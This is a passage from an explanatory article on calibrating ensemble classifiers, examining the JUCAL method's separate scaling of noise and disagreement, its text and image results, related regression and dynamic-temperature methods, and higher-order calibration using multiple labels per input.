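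A single temperature did little for the larger ensembles partly because of how their members were chosen. Greedy selection is based on NLL at T = 1, so it favours combinations whose average needs no temperature. The ensembles of five had more left to correct. On full IMDB, for example, five members scored 0.1171 unscaled, 0.1018 with one temperature and 0.1005 with JUCAL, so the temperature gave 92% of the total improvement. Its share was 70% on full SST-2 but only 7% on full SetFit.

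On SetFit, where JUCAL gained most in absolute terms, NLL is much higher in the full version than in the reduced one, even though the models had ten times as much training data. This may be partly because the full version offered only 25 models to choose from, compared with 100 in the reduced one.

Heiss and colleagues also tried selecting members with the JUCAL constants already applied. This lowered the NLL on full SetFit from 0.4972 to 0.4909 but raised it on the reduced version, from 0.3480 to at least 0.3516. They consider the benefit negligible compared with that of JUCAL itself.

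#### Ranking and prediction sets

Because JUCAL uses disagreement, it can change which inputs get an ensemble's least confident predictions. On full SetFit with fifty members, the error rate averaged over every possible share of rejected predictions fell from 9.8% to 7.6%. On full IMDB it fell from 1.6% to about 1.5%. A pooled temperature left both figures unchanged.

The researchers also measured prediction sets, which are lists of candidate classes long enough to include the true class a chosen share of the time. They set that share at 99.9% for DBpedia and 99% for the other datasets. Shorter lists are more useful, and a list with one class may need no human review.

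| Dataset, 50 members | Classes | Pool-then-calibrate | JUCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, reduced | 14 | 1.65 | 1.31 |
| News, full | 4 | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| SetFit, full | 3 | 2.65 | 2.23 |
| IMDB, reduced | 2 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The five-member ensemble on the reduced DBpedia was an exception. Its average list grew from 1.37 classes without scaling to 1.43 with one temperature and 1.45 with JUCAL.

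#### Images and the ECE

The same researchers tested JUCAL on image models as well as text models. They applied it to convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They conclude that, with very few exceptions, no baseline significantly beat JUCAL on any measure across all their experiments. They present the image results in charts without a table of numbers, which makes the size of the gains harder to judge.

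The JUCAL paper puts ECE in an appendix because it isn't a proper scoring rule. The appendix compares JUCAL with calibrate-then-pool, the paper's name for scaling the members before averaging. JUCAL's ECE was as good as or better than calibrate-then-pool's in all 24 text experiments and in six image experiments. The paper's written summary doesn't include a similar claim about JUCAL and pool-then-calibrate.

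### Five members against fifty

The most practical claim for JUCAL is that five members corrected this way can outperform fifty with a pooled temperature, at about a tenth of the cost per prediction. Heiss and colleagues write that this holds on most datasets and measures. Counting the datasets on which the smaller ensemble had the better mean gives a more mixed picture:

| Measure | Full datasets | Reduced datasets |
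|---|---|---|
| NLL | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Accuracy averaged over rejection rates | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Separation of each class from the others | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Size of prediction sets | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The claim is well supported for models trained on the full datasets but mostly fails for those trained on the reduced ones. On the reduced tweet dataset, an ensemble of five with JUCAL scored 0.5205, clearly worse than the 0.4979 for an ensemble of fifty with one temperature. When models are trained on little data, adding more of them seems to help in ways that rescaling five can't.

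The saving can also be less than tenfold. Only 25 models were available for the full versions of DBpedia and SetFit, so an ensemble of fifty must have included some models more than once. Each distinct model needs to run only once, so the larger ensemble would take at most 25 forward passes, compared with up to five for the smaller one.

### What a shared member temperature already gives

Some of JUCAL's gain may come from scaling the members before averaging, rather than from its second constant. A fair test of that constant would compare JUCAL with scaling every member by one shared temperature before averaging.

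Calibrate-then-pool is the closest the experiments come to this comparison. Heiss and colleagues report that it came second to JUCAL overall on every measure except the ECE. Like JUCAL, it improved class separation on all the text datasets and made the prediction sets significantly smaller. Part of JUCAL's advantage therefore comes from scaling before pooling. The detailed tables omit calibrate-then-pool, so they don't show how large that part is.

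It is also unclear how closely calibrate-then-pool matches a shared member temperature, since the paper doesn't explain how the method's temperature was chosen. Calibrate-then-pool had one of the worst ECEs of the methods tested, as one would expect if its temperature had been fitted to the members' own scores, which leaves the average underconfident. A temperature chosen to minimize the ensemble's NLL might have come closer to JUCAL.

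Fredsgaard and Schmidt found almost no difference between a shared temperature applied before averaging and one applied after. Their ensembles combined networks of a single design, while the text ensembles could combine several designs of very different sizes. The order of scaling can matter more when the members differ more, which may explain why the two studies disagree.

The tables also do not list the fitted constants. A c2 above 1 would mean that the members disagreed too little. A c2 below 1 would move the ensemble towards the geometric pool, and the gain might then come from combining the members better rather than from correcting too little disagreement. A user who fits JUCAL should check c2 before drawing conclusions about her ensemble.

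### Two constants in regression

The idea of separate constants came from work on predicting numbers. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, build a prediction interval around an estimate by adding two widths,

estimate ± (γ1 × aleatoric width + γ2 × epistemic width).

They try more than 4,000 values of the ratio λ = γ2/γ1. For each one, they find the smallest γ1 that makes the intervals cover the required share of calibration examples. They then keep the λ with the lowest quantile loss, a proper scoring rule for the ends of an interval. Unlike the single factor in the soil-carbon study, this procedure can change the balance between the two kinds of uncertainty. It is also simpler than JUCAL because interval widths can be added, unlike class probabilities.

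In simulations with a 90% target, intervals based only on noise covered too few outcomes where data were scarce. Intervals based only on disagreement covered slightly too few where data were plentiful and became too wide elsewhere. CLEAR's coverage stayed near 90% throughout. This is the regression version of the problem with A and E.

On 17 real datasets, the intervals based only on disagreement were on average 17.5% wider than CLEAR's, and those based only on noise were 28.3% wider. Estimating the noise from the ensemble's errors instead of the raw values reduced the second figure to 3%, so much of the improvement in width came from estimating the noise well. These intervals still had a quantile loss 9.4% higher than CLEAR's.

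The fitted ratio λ also changed sensibly with the data. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, it was 0.64 when the models were given only two features of each house and 14.45 when they were given all of them. Cutting the training data to a fifth raised λ to 100, the largest value on the grid, so the best ratio may have been higher.

Azizi and colleagues, whose smallest calibration set had 150 examples, warn that two constants could overfit smaller sets and suggest that prior assumptions about the constants might help. Heiss and Bin Yu worked on both CLEAR and JUCAL, so the regression results support the idea but aren't an independent test of it.

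### Temperatures that vary between inputs

Pool-then-calibrate can also go beyond one temperature by letting T depend on the input. Wu and Gales tried this with dynamic temperature scaling, which sorts the averaged predictions into regions by confidence and fits a temperature for each. They got the following results with six regions on CIFAR-100.

| Network | ECE, one temperature | ECE, six temperatures | NLL, one temperature | NLL, six temperatures |
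|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.022 | 0.023 | 1.929 | 1.928 |
| DenseNet-100 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.612 | 0.610 |

The ECE improved clearly for two of the four designs, and the NLL barely changed. With temperatures of 0.61 and 1.58, the method would correct the earlier ensemble that gave 0.7 to half its inputs and 0.9 to the rest. The method can't help with A and E, because they have the same confidence and so fall into the same region.

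Using a different temperature in each confidence region can also reverse the ranking of inputs near a boundary. If the temperature is 0.61 below a confidence of 0.8 and 1.58 above it, a two-class prediction of 0.79 rises to 0.90, while one of 0.81 falls to 0.71.

The temperature could instead depend on disagreement. Let d be the members' mean divergence from p̄, and set

T = exp(a + b·d).

Input A has d = 0 and needs T = 0.61, while E has d = 0.168 and needs T = 2.09. The rule matches both temperatures when a = −0.49 and b = 7.3. It has two constants, like JUCAL, but it never changes the top class. When b is zero, it becomes pool-then-calibrate. Neither Wu and Gales nor Heiss and colleagues tested such a rule, so its value on real data is an open question.

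### Noise and ignorance after the correction

As with a shared member temperature, the entropy of JUCAL's final prediction still divides exactly into a noise part and a disagreement part. For A and E, in nats, the parts are:

| | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unscaled | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| A, JUCAL | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| E, unscaled | 0.611 | 0.443 | 0.168 |
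| E, c1 = 0.61 and c2 = 1 | 0.606 | 0.363 | 0.243 |
| E, JUCAL | 0.673 | 0.262 | 0.411 |

Raising c2 from 1 to 1.40 increases the disagreement on E, as intended, but it also lowers the estimate of noise from 0.363 to 0.262. Heiss and colleagues acknowledge that no method can adjust one kind of uncertainty without affecting the other. For example, if the average is uniform, total entropy is at its maximum, so one part can grow only if the other shrinks. With five networks on CIFAR-10, they found that a large c2 could reduce the noise estimate and a large c1 could reduce disagreement.

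#### The effect of more training data

According to *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, any measure of epistemic uncertainty must fall as the training set grows and rise as the models become more flexible. Heiss and colleagues checked the first requirement by comparing results on the reduced and full versions of the text datasets. After JUCAL, disagreement was lower with the full training data on all six datasets for ensembles of fifty, and on five of six for ensembles of five. The noise estimate did not fall consistently and rose on average.

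This is the expected pattern, but they give no matching figures for unscaled ensembles, which may behave the same way. The chosen models also differed between the two versions of several datasets.

They suggest that such estimates could show where more data would help. From the reduced versions alone, one might have expected more data to help on IMDB, SST-2 and the tweets but not on DBpedia or SetFit. With fifty members and JUCAL, the NLL did fall by 22% on IMDB and 17% on SST-2, but by only 6% on the tweets, the same as on DBpedia. They call the estimates noisy and hard to compare across datasets.

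### Several labels for the same input

We can't tell from a good NLL whether JUCAL has divided the uncertainty correctly. The E inputs might all have a true probability of 0.6 for the first class, in which case all their uncertainty is noise. Or 60% of them might always belong to the first class and the rest to the second, in which case none of it is noise. With one label per input, both cases produce the same data and the same best prediction.

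Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, solve this by collecting more than one label for each input. In their example, a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast for each X-ray in a set. If every scan is ambiguous, two doctors judging independently will disagree on about half of them. They will always agree if half of the patients clearly need a cast and the rest clearly don't.

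Two labels for the same E input would differ 48% of the time if every true probability were 0.6, and never if every label were certain. JUCAL's adjusted members, at 0.997 and 0.203, imply a rate of 16%. JUCAL's fit doesn't ensure that this figure is right, but a user with second labels for these inputs could check it.

Ahdritz and colleagues treat an ensemble's output as a mixture of probability vectors instead of a single average. They call a model higher-order calibrated if, among all the inputs that receive the same mixture, the true probability vectors occur in the mixture's proportions. They prove that, for such a model, the members' mean entropy equals the true noise averaged over those inputs, and their disagreement equals the average divergence of the true vectors from their mean. The proof makes no assumptions about how the data arose.

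In practice, one can only approximate this with k labels per input, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Two labels are enough if one measures uncertainty with the quantity behind the Brier score instead of the entropy. One method takes an existing model and learns the mixture for each group of inputs that receive the same prediction, but the number of examples it needs grows as K^k for K classes. With ten classes, going from two labels to three multiplies that factor by ten.

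*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) also relies on extra labels, in a system that handles both images and text. It fits one correction to labels for whether the image and text match. It fits the other to labels for errors of meaning, using only the matched examples. Each score therefore predicts a different kind of failure, whereas JUCAL fits both constants to the same class labels.

Second labels are easy to get when several people can judge the same photograph, or when a large model can label examples for a smaller one. They don't exist for outcomes that happen once, such as whether a particular patient recovers. Heiss and colleagues had only one label per text in their experiments, so they could test JUCAL's predictions but not how it divided the uncertainty between the two kinds.
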